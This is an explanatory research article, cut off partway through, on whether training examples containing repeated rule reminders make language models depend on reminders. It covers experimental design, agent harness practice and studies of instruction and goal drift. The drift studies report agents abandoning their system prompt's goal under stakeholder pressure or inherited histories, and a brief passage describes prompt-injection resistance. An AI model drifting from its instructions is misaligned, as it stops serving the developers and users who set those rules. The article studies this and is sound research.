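# Do repeated reminders in training data create models that need reminders to stay aligned?

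## What would it mean for a model to need reminders?

A reminder is text added partway through a conversation that repeats, or points back to, a rule the language model should already follow. Developers insert reminders into live conversations with users in the hope that the model will follow the rule more often just after reading it. They also leave reminders in the example conversations they use to train models. If every example shows the rule being followed right after a reminder, the model may learn to follow the rule when reminded, and may behave worse without a reminder.

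Reminders can help a model that was never trained with them, so evidence that reminders help a model is not by itself evidence that training with reminders made the model need them.

### Context and turns

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic for developers who build on its Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a reply, including the reply itself. At each turn of a conversation, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies and the new user message. When a conversation nearly fills the window, a developer can use compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

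The developer's standing instructions normally go in the system prompt, before all the messages. By the fortieth turn, thousands of words may separate a rule there from the reply it should govern. A reminder puts the rule close to the reply again. It can be a short pointer ("keep to the length limit") or a re-injection, which inserts the full original instructions again.

### What training on a conversation changes

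After the main training run, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, each example is a conversation in which every message has a role (system, user or assistant). A chat template joins the messages into one sequence, with markers between the roles. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that each token in the sequence becomes more probable given the tokens before it.

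Developers mostly want the model to learn to write the assistant's replies and have no use for a model that imitates the user. They therefore apply loss masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the training objective. In the form that *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives for multi-turn conversations, and with slightly simpler notation, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \,\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

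where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $w_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in assistant replies and 0 for all others. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training tool, this is a setting that a developer switches on for conversational data.

A reminder in a user or system message has $m_t = 0$, so the model isn't trained to write reminders, but it still sees the reminder in $w_{<t}$ for every reply that follows. Training raises the probability of a good reply *given that the reminder is there*, and the probability of the same reply without the reminder changes only as far as the learning carries over. *P^2O* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with helper prompts, likewise argues that training a model with the helper template in context improves behaviour in that context, but does not explicitly transfer the improvement to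 the context without the template, and can leave the model dependent on the template at evaluation time.

How many replies are trained under a reminder also depends on which replies count toward the loss, so two teams could train quite different habits from the same dataset. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two schemes used for Mellum 2, a recent language model. For the variant that answers directly, the developers computed the loss on every assistant turn. For the variant that reasons first, they computed it only on the final assistant turn, with earlier turns as context, and split each conversation into several examples with different final turns. Suppose a conversation has ten replies and a single reminder, just before the last reply. Computing the loss on every turn gives nine training targets without a reminder and one with it. Computing it only on the last turn, without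 splitting the conversation, leaves just the target with the reminder.

### Three stages at which a reminder can appear

A reminder given to the person or model writing the replies for a training dataset can improve those replies, even if the model trained on them never sees the reminder. Deliberative alignment, a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, works in a similar way. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes developers using safety policies to guide the generation of examples, then removing the policies from the final dataset.

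In training, it matters whether the reminder is still in the example when the weights change. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) kept the reminders in. They trained a small agent, a model that acts through software tools, under a long prompt with reminders to use no more authority than a task needs. They worried that the model would come to rely on the prompt it trained with, which they call a dependency effect, so they also tested it with that wording removed.

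Deployment is the last stage, when the finished model talks to users and the developer decides whether to keep reminding it. The developer can make a separate choice about reminders at each of the three stages. They can use a reminder to shape the replies, remove it before training and restore it at deployment. They can also keep it in the training examples but leave it out of every live conversation, which is the combination that raises the worry about dependence.

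### Internalised and conditional behaviour

Let $x$ be a conversation up to the point where the model must reply, $c$ the reminder and $y$ the reply. Then $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's distribution over replies without the reminder, and $p(y \mid x, c)$ is its distribution with the reminder. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) illustrates how text in the context affects a model differently from text in the training data. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 as context will predict 64 next. If it is instead fine-tuned on that list, it will not predict 64 unprompted, though it will pick up the pattern quickly once the counting starts.

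Internalised behaviour is behaviour that a model shows without any text in the context asking for it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use the word in this sense: a student model has internalised a context when it reproduces, without that context, what a teacher model does with it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, ask for something further. If the trained model has truly absorbed $c$, then adding $c$ should be redundant, and its own two distributions should agree:

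$$p(y \mid x) \approx p(y \mid x, c).$$

If the context still helps, the model has not fully internalised the behaviour. The other case is conditional behaviour, which is much stronger when a particular cue from training is present.

A model can produce the same distribution of replies with and without the reminder and still be badly behaved, since it may break the rule in both cases. Matching distributions are also a stricter condition than most developers need, because a reminder may change how a model phrases a refusal without doing any harm. The more relevant quantity for a rule is the total probability of the replies that follow it. Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the reminder changes this probability by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ on average, where $K$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p(y \mid x)$ to $p(y \mid x, c)$, a measure of how far apart two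 distributions are. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the average change to 10 percentage points. A small change in this probability does not imply a small divergence, because two very different distributions can contain the same share of rule-following replies.

What $x$ should contain depends on the rule. Some rules, such as honesty, should hold even when nothing in the context states them. For these, $x$ should contain no instruction, and the comparison tests whether the model has internalised the rule. Other rules exist only because a developer wrote them into a system prompt ("answer in French"), and a model that followed them unasked would be broken. For these, $x$ includes the original instruction, and the comparison tests whether stating the rule once is enough.

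### Presence and recency

A model might need the reminder to be somewhere in its context, or it might need the reminder to be close to the reply. Comparing conversations with and without a reminder doesn't distinguish between these, because the reminder usually comes right before the reply. Distinguishing them takes at least three versions of the same conversation: one without the reminder, one with it many turns back, and one with it just before the reply. If the distant reminder works as well as the near one, the model only needs it to be somewhere in context, but if the distant reminder works no better than none, the model needs it close to the reply.

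Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, use a similar design for a different cue, a score printed beside one option of a multiple-choice question. They keep the question and the correct answer fixed and test each model with the cue absent, in its usual place, or moved to a wrong option. A test of reminders also needs to control for length, because deleting a reminder shortens the conversation. Neutral text of the same size can take its place. It is also worth testing paraphrased reminders, since a model may have learned to respond to one familiar sentence rather than to the rule it states.

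According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a system message that a developer adds partway through a conversation stays in the context by default, so thirty turns later it is still present but no longer recent. The developer can instead mark the message so that the model stops receiving it once the next user message arrives. Recency is also relevant to drift, in which a model gradually follows a rule less well as a conversation grows. Drift can occur even in a model that never saw a reminder in training.

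### The two-by-two test

Showing that training created a need for reminders requires two models and two test conditions. One model trains on examples with reminders and the other on the same examples without them, then each is tested with and without reminders. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) used a similar grid that crossed the prompt template used in training with the one used at test time.

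Let $F_{ij}$ be the rate at which a model follows the rule. The index $i$ is 1 if its training examples contained reminders and 0 if not, and $j$ does the same for the test conversations. The reminder gap of a model is

$$G_i = F_{i1} - F_{i0},$$

its rate with a reminder minus its rate without one. Training-induced dependence is

$$D = F_{00} - F_{10},$$

the unreminded rule-following that the model lost because the reminders stayed in its training examples. The gap takes one model to measure. The dependence takes two.

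A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. A developer has trained Model A with reminders but has not yet trained a counterpart without them. Models B and C are two possible results of training that counterpart.

| Invented model | Reminders in training | Follows rule when reminded | Follows rule when not reminded | Reminder gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
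| B | No | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| C | No | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

Model A follows the rule far less often when nobody repeats it, but the developer can't tell from its scores alone whether the reminders in training caused this. If the missing run, without reminders, would have produced Model B, the same 25-point gap would have appeared anyway. $D$ would then be 65 − 70 = −5 points, meaning the reminders slightly *improved* unreminded behaviour. If the run would have produced Model C, $D$ would be 85 − 70 = 15 points, meaning the reminders made unreminded behaviour substantially worse.

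Comparing the two gaps is better than looking at one, but it can still mislead, because

$$G_1 - G_0 = D + (F_{11} - F_{01}).$$

The gap widens by 20 points from A to C. Fifteen of those points come from worse performance without reminders and five from better performance with them. If the whole increase came from better performance with reminders, the model would be no worse without them, and the wider gap would be little reason to change the training.

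For a fair comparison, both runs should start from the same model and use the same conversations, the same replies and the same amount of training. It is easy to change the replies by accident. If the developer also removes the reminders when generating the replies, the replies may follow the rule less often, and $D$ then mixes the effect of reading reminders in training with the effect of learning from worse examples. The untrained starting model can't replace the run without reminders. Tu and Tu compared their trained agent with its starting point, with and without the reminder wording, which gives the reminder gap before and after training but not training-induced dependence. When tested without reminders, Model A might have risen from 60% to 70% during training and still ended 15 points lower than it would have after the same training without reminders.

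With 200 independent test conversations per cell, the 15-point difference between A and C has a standard error of about 4 points and is hard to attribute to chance. The 5-point difference between A and B has a standard error of nearly 5 points and could easily be noise. Neither standard error includes the variation between repeated training runs.

### Four ways to build a training example

Suppose a developer has a long conversation in which the system prompt states a rule, several reminders repeat it, and every reply follows it. The developer could do four things with that text before training.

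- Keep every reminder. The model trains on good replies in the context that produced them, and most of those replies come shortly after a restatement of the rule.
- Keep only the first instruction. The model trains to follow a rule stated once, perhaps many turns earlier. Meta did this in Ghost Attention, a technique from *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an earlier family of chat models.
- Remove the instruction and all the reminders. The model trains to behave this way unasked, which is the aim of context distillation: generating answers with an instruction in the context, then training the model to give them without it.
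- Mix the versions, so that some examples contain reminders and others do not.

If every training example keeps its reminder, the model could learn either "always follow the rule" or "follow the rule when reminded", because both predict the same replies. Jia and Wu make the equivalent point about their printed scores, which is that when the cue always marks the correct option, a model can match the correct labels either by solving the task or by following the cue. They define the cue's reliability as the share of training examples in which it points to the right answer, and they treat reliability as something an experimenter can raise or lower.

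In a mixed dataset, the share of examples that contain a reminder can be varied in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because an unreliable score points to a wrong answer, while a missing reminder doesn't point to any answer. What the mixture teaches depends on the replies in the unreminded examples. If those replies follow the rule, they are direct evidence against "only when reminded". If they come from ordinary conversations in which the model sometimes broke the rule, the reminder does predict good behaviour, and the mixture teaches the model to follow the rule only when reminded, which it was meant to prevent.

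## Where do developers repeat rules, in training data and in live conversations?

Developers publish a lot about the reminders they insert into live conversations and much less about reminders in their training data. Many live reminders appear in agents, where a model may make dozens of tool calls between user messages. The software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, runs those calls and can add text before each reply.

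### Why new instructions go at the end

Reprocessing a long conversation at every turn takes a lot of computation, so providers offer prompt caching, which reuses earlier work on text that hasn't changed. Anthropic explains that each request to Claude begins with the tool definitions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages. The cache only works up to the first difference from a recent request. If a developer edits one sentence of the system prompt after forty turns, the model has to process all forty turns again. The model only has to process the new sentence if the developer adds it at the end of the conversation instead.

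Anthropic therefore lets developers add system messages partway through a conversation. Each one must directly follow a user message or the result of a tool call, and the assistant's reply must come next. The API rejects system messages in most other positions, including the start of the message list. So a reminder added this way is always the most recent text before the next reply.

When instructions conflict, system messages take precedence over user messages, and later system messages take precedence over earlier ones, including the original system prompt. A developer can therefore change a rule by sending a new system message. A reminder of an unchanged rule has nothing to override, so any benefit has to come from the repetition itself. A carelessly paraphrased reminder also carries a small risk of changing the rule by accident. If the system prompt sets a limit of 200 words and a later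 reminder asks for "about a page", the model has grounds to follow the reminder.

Anthropic recommends putting rules that should apply to the whole conversation in the system prompt. It suggests repetition in narrower cases. For example, when a developer switches on a mode that gives the model standing permission to do something expensive, such as launching several agents at once, it suggests a short refresher every several turns and a notice when the mode ends.

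### Reminders that last one turn

Anthropic calls a system message turn-scoped if the developer has set it to disappear at the next user message. Tool results count as user messages, so a turn-scoped reminder lasts for only one step in a chain of tool calls. To keep it in view, the developer adds a new copy after each result and leaves the old copies in the stored history. The model reads only the newest copy, so the old ones use no tokens. Deleting the old copies would change the history, which would break the cache and, on Anthropic's recent models, invalidate saved reasoning from later turns.

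This could matter if a company later turns such a conversation into training data. If it saves the conversation as the model would read it at the end, at most the last reminder remains, and all the earlier replies seem to follow the rule unprompted. If it saves what the model read at each step, every reply has a reminder just above it. The same session can therefore produce either reminded or mostly unreminded training examples, depending on the file format, and the company may not have considered that this choice could affect alignment.

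Pydantic's *System Reminders*, the documentation for part of an open-source agent framework, describes reminders that a developer can set to appear every few requests or whenever some condition holds. By default the model sees a reminder for one request only, so with an interval of five, it sees the reminder on the fifth and tenth requests but not on the four in between. Pydantic warns that such a reminder "adds recency; it doesn't keep a rule in force", and advises putting a rule that must hold at every step in the agent's standing instructions, which are sent with every request.

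The framework also has lasting reminders, meant for things the model must do several steps later, such as running the tests before finishing. Each one stays in the history, so a run of 100 requests with a reminder every ten requests accumulates ten copies. The developer can instead have the software skip a reminder while an identical copy is still in the history, and add it again if compaction removes that copy.

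### How OpenDev decides when to remind

When reminders come at fixed intervals, most will arrive when the model doesn't need one. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a more selective design for OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The motivating example is an agent whose system prompt tells it to run tests after every edit. It does this for a few turns, then stops without saying so after about 20 tool calls. Bui reports seeing such failures consistently in sessions with more than 15 tool calls, and considers inserting the whole system prompt again a waste of tokens.

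1. After each round of tool use, eight detectors check the state of the conversation. One fires if the agent has read files five or more times in a row, another if a tool failed and the agent didn't retry, and another if the agent says it has finished while items remain on its to-do list.
2. The software picks a short template for that problem and fills in the details, such as the names of the unfinished items.
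3. It checks a counter. A reminder about unfinished items can appear at most twice and one about recovering from an error at most three times, while some notices appear only once.
4. If the reminder is still under its limit, the software adds it as a user message immediately before the model's next reply.

Once a reminder reaches its limit, the software stops sending it and accepts the agent's decision. Bui added the limits because some early reminders appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them.

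OpenDev works with whichever model the user chooses, so its design is evidence about deployment, not training. But sessions like these would make awkward training data, because the reminder appears when the agent has just made a mistake and, if it works, the next reply corrects the mistake. Training on every assistant reply would teach the model to make the mistake first and correct it after a reminder. Training on only the corrected replies would remove the mistakes from the training targets, but every remaining example of good behaviour would follow a reminder.

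Bui also compared sending the reminder as a system message with sending it as a user message. Early versions used system messages, and user messages produced "noticeably higher compliance rates". Bui gives no number for the difference when describing the comparison, so it's hard to know how much to rely on it. Bui suggests that the model treats a recent user message as something that needs a response, but gives less attention to one more system message. The paper isn't entirely consistent about this, since its account of error recovery says the software inserts recovery instructions as system messages.

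This is consistent with Anthropic's order of precedence, which covers whose instruction a model should follow when a developer and a user disagree. A reminder to finish the to-do list involves no such disagreement. A model could give system messages more authority in a dispute and still respond more readily to a reminder that looks like it came from the user. The result could also differ between models.

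### What OpenAI and Google recommend

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the developer guide for its current models, describes a change that could lead developers to repeat rules by accident. One of OpenAI's interfaces has a separate field for top-level instructions, and starting with GPT-6.2, it places the field's contents after the conversation. OpenAI advises developers to move reusable rules into a message at the beginning, where they can be cached, and to keep the field for guidance about the current request. If a developer upgrades without reading this and sends the same rules in the field every time, the full instructions will appear next to every reply.

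Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that in a complex request, the model may drop prohibitions, formatting rules or word limits that appear too early. It recommends putting the most critical restrictions on the last line, and placing instructions after the material when the prompt includes whole books or codebases. Both companies' advice concerns where to put a rule, and a rule placed late in the prompt is recent even if it is stated only once.

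### What training reports disclose

To tell whether a laboratory's training could have produced a need for reminders, an outsider would want to know whether the developers repeated the rule while generating the examples, whether the repetitions stayed in the training text, and whether the loss included them. A leaked system prompt or a comment in a product's source code may show what text the deployed model receives, but it can't settle these questions, because the developers may have trained the model on different text.

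The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company Reflection built its model Beam, is one of the more informative public accounts. For safety training, Reflection put its safety policy in the system prompt while generating examples and removed the policy before training on them, much as in deliberative alignment. This answers the first two questions for a policy stated at the start of a conversation, but it doesn't show how Reflection would handle a rule repeated at turns ten, twenty and thirty.

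To teach the model its identity, Reflection used supervised examples, half with Beam's default system prompt and half with a generic one along the lines of "You are a helpful assistant". The stated aim was to get the identity into the weights. The generic half serves that aim because, in those examples, the model identifies itself correctly without its usual prompt.

Reflection also trained Beam to keep following instructions from earlier in a conversation. A simulated user introduces an instruction, triggers a conditional one or revises an old one, and Beam writes the final reply. In reinforcement learning, the reply earns a reward only if it satisfies every instruction still in force. A separate judge model receives a list of those instructions, while Beam receives the conversation history and has to work out which ones still apply. This is close to the opposite of training with reminders,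 because Beam must use an instruction from earlier in the conversation to succeed.

The supervised part of this instruction-following training made up 2.83% of the examples in that stage but only 0.51% of the tokens. Ordinary multi-turn conversations made up 15.10% of the examples and 24.53% of the tokens, so the average instruction-following example was about a ninth as long as the average ordinary conversation. Practice at remembering a rule over a short conversation may not carry over to a very long one.

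Reflection did leave an instruction in every example when it used reinforcement learning to teach Beam to decline factual questions if it didn't know the answer. Each task came with one of ten versions of a developer message encouraging short answers. Varying the wording makes the model less likely to tie the behaviour to one particular sentence, but it could still tie the behaviour to requests for short answers in general.

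Developers sometimes want a behaviour to depend on a cue. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia describes a chat template that puts an empty reasoning block at the start of a reply to switch the model into answering without reasoning. The switch would be useless if the model answered that way regardless of the cue, but a model should follow a safety rule with or without a cue.

There is also a case for leaving reminders in training data. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes an agent with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about whole books by taking notes and clearing old text from its context. Its developers trained it with the same note tool, prompts and context layout that it would have at test time, and it reached about 68% accuracy. GPT-5.5, running in the same harness without that training, never wrote a note and reached 13.1%. The developers conclude that a model should learn context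 management together with the harness it will use. By that reasoning, a model that will run in a harness that inserts reminders should also see them in training. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching the prompts, because MEMENTO was also trained on the task, while GPT-5.5 had neither advantage. The result also may not apply to a rule about honesty, which should hold outside a harness, because note-taking only makes sense inside one.

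*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the usual convention of masking prompts and training only on the assistant's text, partly because a model can otherwise memorise prompts. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a report on a tiny Spanish-language cybersecurity model, describes following this convention. Another very small model, the Turkish-language *ufakzeka-1* (2026), was instead trained with a weight of 0.2 on prompt tokens, where full masking would give them zero. If prompts weighted this way contained reminders, the model would learn to reply after them and, weakly, to write them. Neither model is strong evidence of what large laboratories do.

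These accounts don't establish whether any leading laboratory trains its models on conversations that repeat an unchanged rule turn after turn. This would be easy to do, especially for a company that trains on sessions from its own agent products, but the idea that any laboratory does it is a guess based on incentives.

### Training models to recognise reminders

AI labs treat reminders as instructions a model should obey. MiniMax (2026), a Chinese AI company, lists them among the instructions a coding agent must follow, alongside the system prompt, the user's requests and a project's own rule files. In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether models follow such instructions, using 217 coding tasks and 7,098 yes-or-no checks. The harness inserts some reminders that the user never sees, so the researchers recorded the messages that reached the model and based the checks on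 those. They call for training that targets this mixture of instructions.

MiniMax suggests using such checklists as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. That would train models to act on the reminders they receive, which is a reasonable goal. But checking whether a model follows a rule when reminded doesn't show whether it would follow the rule without the reminder, so a model could raise its score while becoming more dependent on reminders. MiniMax reports that its own model improved from 13.3% to 26.1% on the benchmark between two versions. The score is the share of tasks in which the model passes every check. The scores alone don't show that training on reminders was among the changes between versions.

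Anthropic says some of its training can make Claude less responsive to reminders. It trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in system messages, so it advises developers to state what has changed instead of ordering the model to ignore someone. It also trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns. As a side effect, these models can mistake a genuine system message for untrusted text and ignore it if it comes right after a tool result, which is often where a developer would put a reminder in an agent.

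## Do models follow a rule less as the conversation moves away from it?

Many models do, though recent ones tend to follow a rule for longer than models from 2023 and 2024 did. Distance from the rule is only one possible cause. Later text may lead the model to behave differently, or compaction may have deleted the rule. Any of the three can make a model that obeyed the rule at turn 3 disobey it at turn 30, so researchers can't distinguish these causes by counting turns alone.

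### Two chatbots in conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test a copy at a given round, the researchers went back and replaced the message it had received with a test question, then scored the new answer with a short program. For the French prompt, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

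The experiment averaged scores over 200 conversations, each using a random pair from a set of 100 system prompts written for the study. Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages. As the conversation went on, the model's own prompt got further away, and messages that followed a different prompt accumulated. The experiment doesn't show which of these caused the change.

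### How a prompt's share of attention shrinks

Li and colleagues suspected attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier text. For each new token, an attention head gives every token $i$ in the context a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The head then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to 1, so each token gets less weight on average as the conversation gets longer.

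If all the scores are equal, the system prompt's share of attention equals its share of the text. A 500-token prompt gets 25% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 50,000.

Real attention isn't uniform, because training teaches heads to score some tokens much higher than others. Suppose a head gives each prompt token $r$ times the weight of any other token. In a context of $n$ tokens, the prompt's share is then

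$$\frac{500r}{500r + (n - 500)}.$$

A head could learn the $r = 33$ needed to keep the share at 25% in 50,000 tokens. Some heads also put much of their weight on the first token of the text, called an attention sink, which carries little information. A prompt can also have an indirect influence, because later tokens that attended to it carry some of its content forward.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the prompt's effect more directly by giving a model two different prompts followed by identical text and comparing its internal states as the text went on. Past the first few layers, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt and $\alpha$ was between about 0.55 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when the text gets ten times longer. It would eventually fall to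 a tenth if it came only from attention to the prompt and the model attended equally to every token. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the text was mostly unrelated to the prompts. An irrelevant opening sentence doesn't help a model predict an encyclopedia passage, so a rule that still applies might fade more slowly.

### Does lost attention cause the drift?

Li and colleagues tracked attention in one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The share of attention going to the system prompt stayed nearly flat while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the head had attended equally to every token, the share would have fallen smoothly as each token was added, whoever wrote it. The researchers describe their evidence as "merely the co-occurrence of instruction drift and attention decay". Two years later, *Prompting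 Against Persona Drift* (2026), a study of when to insert reminders and what to put in them, still treats attention decay as a hypothesis about what causes drift.

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averaged attention over every head and layer of three open models during five-turn conversations. The share of attention on the system message fell from turn to turn. Llama 3.1 8B's share was smaller than GLM-4-9B's in the first three turns and larger afterwards, and the two models' ranking in rule-following reversed at about the same point. This suggests a link between attention to the system message and rule-following, but the evidence is a single reversal between two models.

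SysBench's scores by turn are also weaker evidence of drift than they seem, because they give the percentage of conversations with no mistake *so far*, which can't rise as a conversation continues. In conversations whose questions build on each other, GPT-4o's score fell from 84.8% after one turn to 33.7% after five. Overall, 76.4% of GPT-4o's replies followed all the relevant rules. If every reply had that chance of being correct, independently of the others, only 26% of conversations would have no mistakes after five turns, even without drift.

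*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) also provides direct evidence against using attention to measure influence. It compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The message made of scrambled words drew the most attention in the layer the researchers measured, but it had no effect on behaviour. The only message that affected behaviour drew a middling amount of attention.

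Changing attention and observing the effect is a better test. Li and colleagues did this with split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention $\pi$ to a power $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 1% becomes 10%. In LLaMA2-chat-70B, this improved rule-following about as much as repeating the system prompt did, but somewhat lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Xiang added a bonus to the prompt's attention scores and found that the prompt's trace stopped fading or even grew. A mild bonus made models follow instructions more often, but they also began to echo the instructions in their replies.

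So extra attention to a rule helps, but that doesn't show that lost attention caused the drift.

### What the earlier replies look like

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) varied both the length of the conversation and its content. Their benchmark, VerIFY, has 28 rules, such as starting every reply with a certain word or never using the letter "y". The user states one rule in the first message. Ready-made exchanges come next, followed by a final question that tests whether the model still follows the rule. The researchers left the assistant's replies in those exchanges unchanged, rewrote them all to follow the rule, or rewrote them all to break it.

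The table shows how often four models followed the rule after 10 turns and after 50, when the filler was trivia questions and answers.

| Model | Earlier replies follow the rule | Earlier replies unaltered | Earlier replies break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 68% → 63% | 39% → 35% | 16% → 14% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77% → 64% | 70% → 56% | 55% → 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71% → 65% | 47% → 38% | 30% → 12% |
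| Llama 3 70B | 83% → 78% | 63% → 49% | 59% → 16% |

Every model followed the rule less often as the conversation got longer, but the quality of its earlier replies usually had a larger effect. At 50 turns, Llama 3 70B followed the rule 61 percentage points more often after good replies than after bad ones, although the rule was about equally far back in both cases. When all the earlier replies were good, its rate fell only 6 points between 10 turns and 50.

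Robinette and colleagues also ran a version with the rule in every user message, including the last one, so distance from the rule could hardly matter. With unaltered earlier replies, Llama 3 70B did better than before but still fell from 75% to 61% as the conversation grew. The most likely explanation is that it was imitating a growing number of earlier replies that ignored the rule.

Even with no rule in the conversation and unaltered replies, the models "followed" the rule about 35% of the time, because many ordinary answers happen to avoid a forbidden word. Gemma 7B's 35% after 50 turns is therefore no better than if nobody had stated the rule. The conversations were also short by current standards, averaging under 5,000 tokens even at 50 turns. All the rules were in user messages, so the results may not carry over to system prompts.

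### Repairing a conversation after one mistake

The same researchers tested six ways to recover from a lapse. They began with a conversation in which every reply followed the rule, inserted a reply that broke it five turns before the final question, and let the model write the replies in between. Without any repair, Gemma 2 27B followed the rule 32% of the time at 50 turns, against 64% when every earlier reply had followed it.

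Five of the methods respond when a reply breaks the rule:

- repeat the rule in the next user message;
- repeat it and explain the mistake;
- replace the bad reply in the history with a corrected one;
- put an explanation, a corrected reply and the rule in the next message;
- replace the conversation with a summary, followed by the rule.

The last method, instruction-guided attention, changes the model itself. It computes attention to the rule separately from attention to everything else, and gives the rule 60% of the combined result. The researchers report it for only two of the models. These are averages over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns:

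| Repair | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 46% | 62% | 80% |
| Repeat the rule | 63% | 78% | 65% | 84% |
| Repeat and explain | 63% | 77% | 65% | 86% |
| Correct the bad reply | 64% | 52% | 61% | 80% |
| Explain, correct and repeat | 54% | 73% | 62% | 85% |
| Summarise and repeat | 61% | 79% | 60% | 79% |
| Instruction-guided attention | 41% | 83% | – | – |

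Robinette and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 79%", which matches the relative gain in Gemma 2 27B, from 46% to 83%. In the other three models, the best repair added 4 to 7 points. Repeating the rule was the simplest repair and helped all four models. Instruction-guided attention made Gemma 7B worse, largely because the model stopped giving proper answers, and stronger settings produced gibberish. The combined repair also made Gemma 7B worse on rules about forbidden words, apparently because the correction repeated those words.

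### Newer models and agents

The VerIFY models are old, and newer ones vary widely. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a routine debugging session. At turn 2 the agent read a policy file with eight formatting rules, and somewhere between turns 5 and 25 it had to write a long incident report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed "never use bullet points" in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Google's Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in 178 such sessions.

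Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the results for individual rules show that only some prohibitions decayed badly. At turn 25, Mistral Large 3 still never used the forbidden word "however" and almost never wrote in the first person. It did badly only on the bans on bullet points and code blocks, both of which are natural in a long technical report. The requirement to include an incident number is also easier to keep following, because the number appears in the model's earlier replies and the model can copy it, whereas a reply without bullet points contains nothing to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from fading attention.

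In another version of the sessions, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools, and the models generally broke more rules. Gamage also tested two of the models with neutral filler of similar length. Length alone accounted for 38% of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the added text mattered more than the amount.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied goals instead of formatting. Their agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt tells it to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions. The paper scores drift from 0 to 1. When the whole budget is invested, the score is the share in stocks that serve the wrong goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at zero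 apart from minor fluctuations.

Then the researchers gave each newer model the history of a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, to continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. The newer models had just held the same goal for 30 steps under the same kind of pressure, so the bad example in the history seems the likely cause of the drift.

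In a harder version of the test, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. When models inherited GPT-4o-mini's history, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. But in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from a bad history, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

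Some apparent drift was also due to an unclear instruction. GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal much better when the system prompt explicitly said that the agent must use the entire budget, including money already in stocks. How well a model followed its system prompt when a user message directly contradicted it was a poor predictor of whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at this, yet it readily inherited drift.

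Other work from 2026 also suggests that competing text weakens rule-following. *IHDec* (2026) found that the influence of system instructions fell most in multi-turn conversations where user messages contradicted them twice. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes agents imitating their own earlier replies and identifies an attention pattern as a possible cause.

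### When a summary deletes the rule

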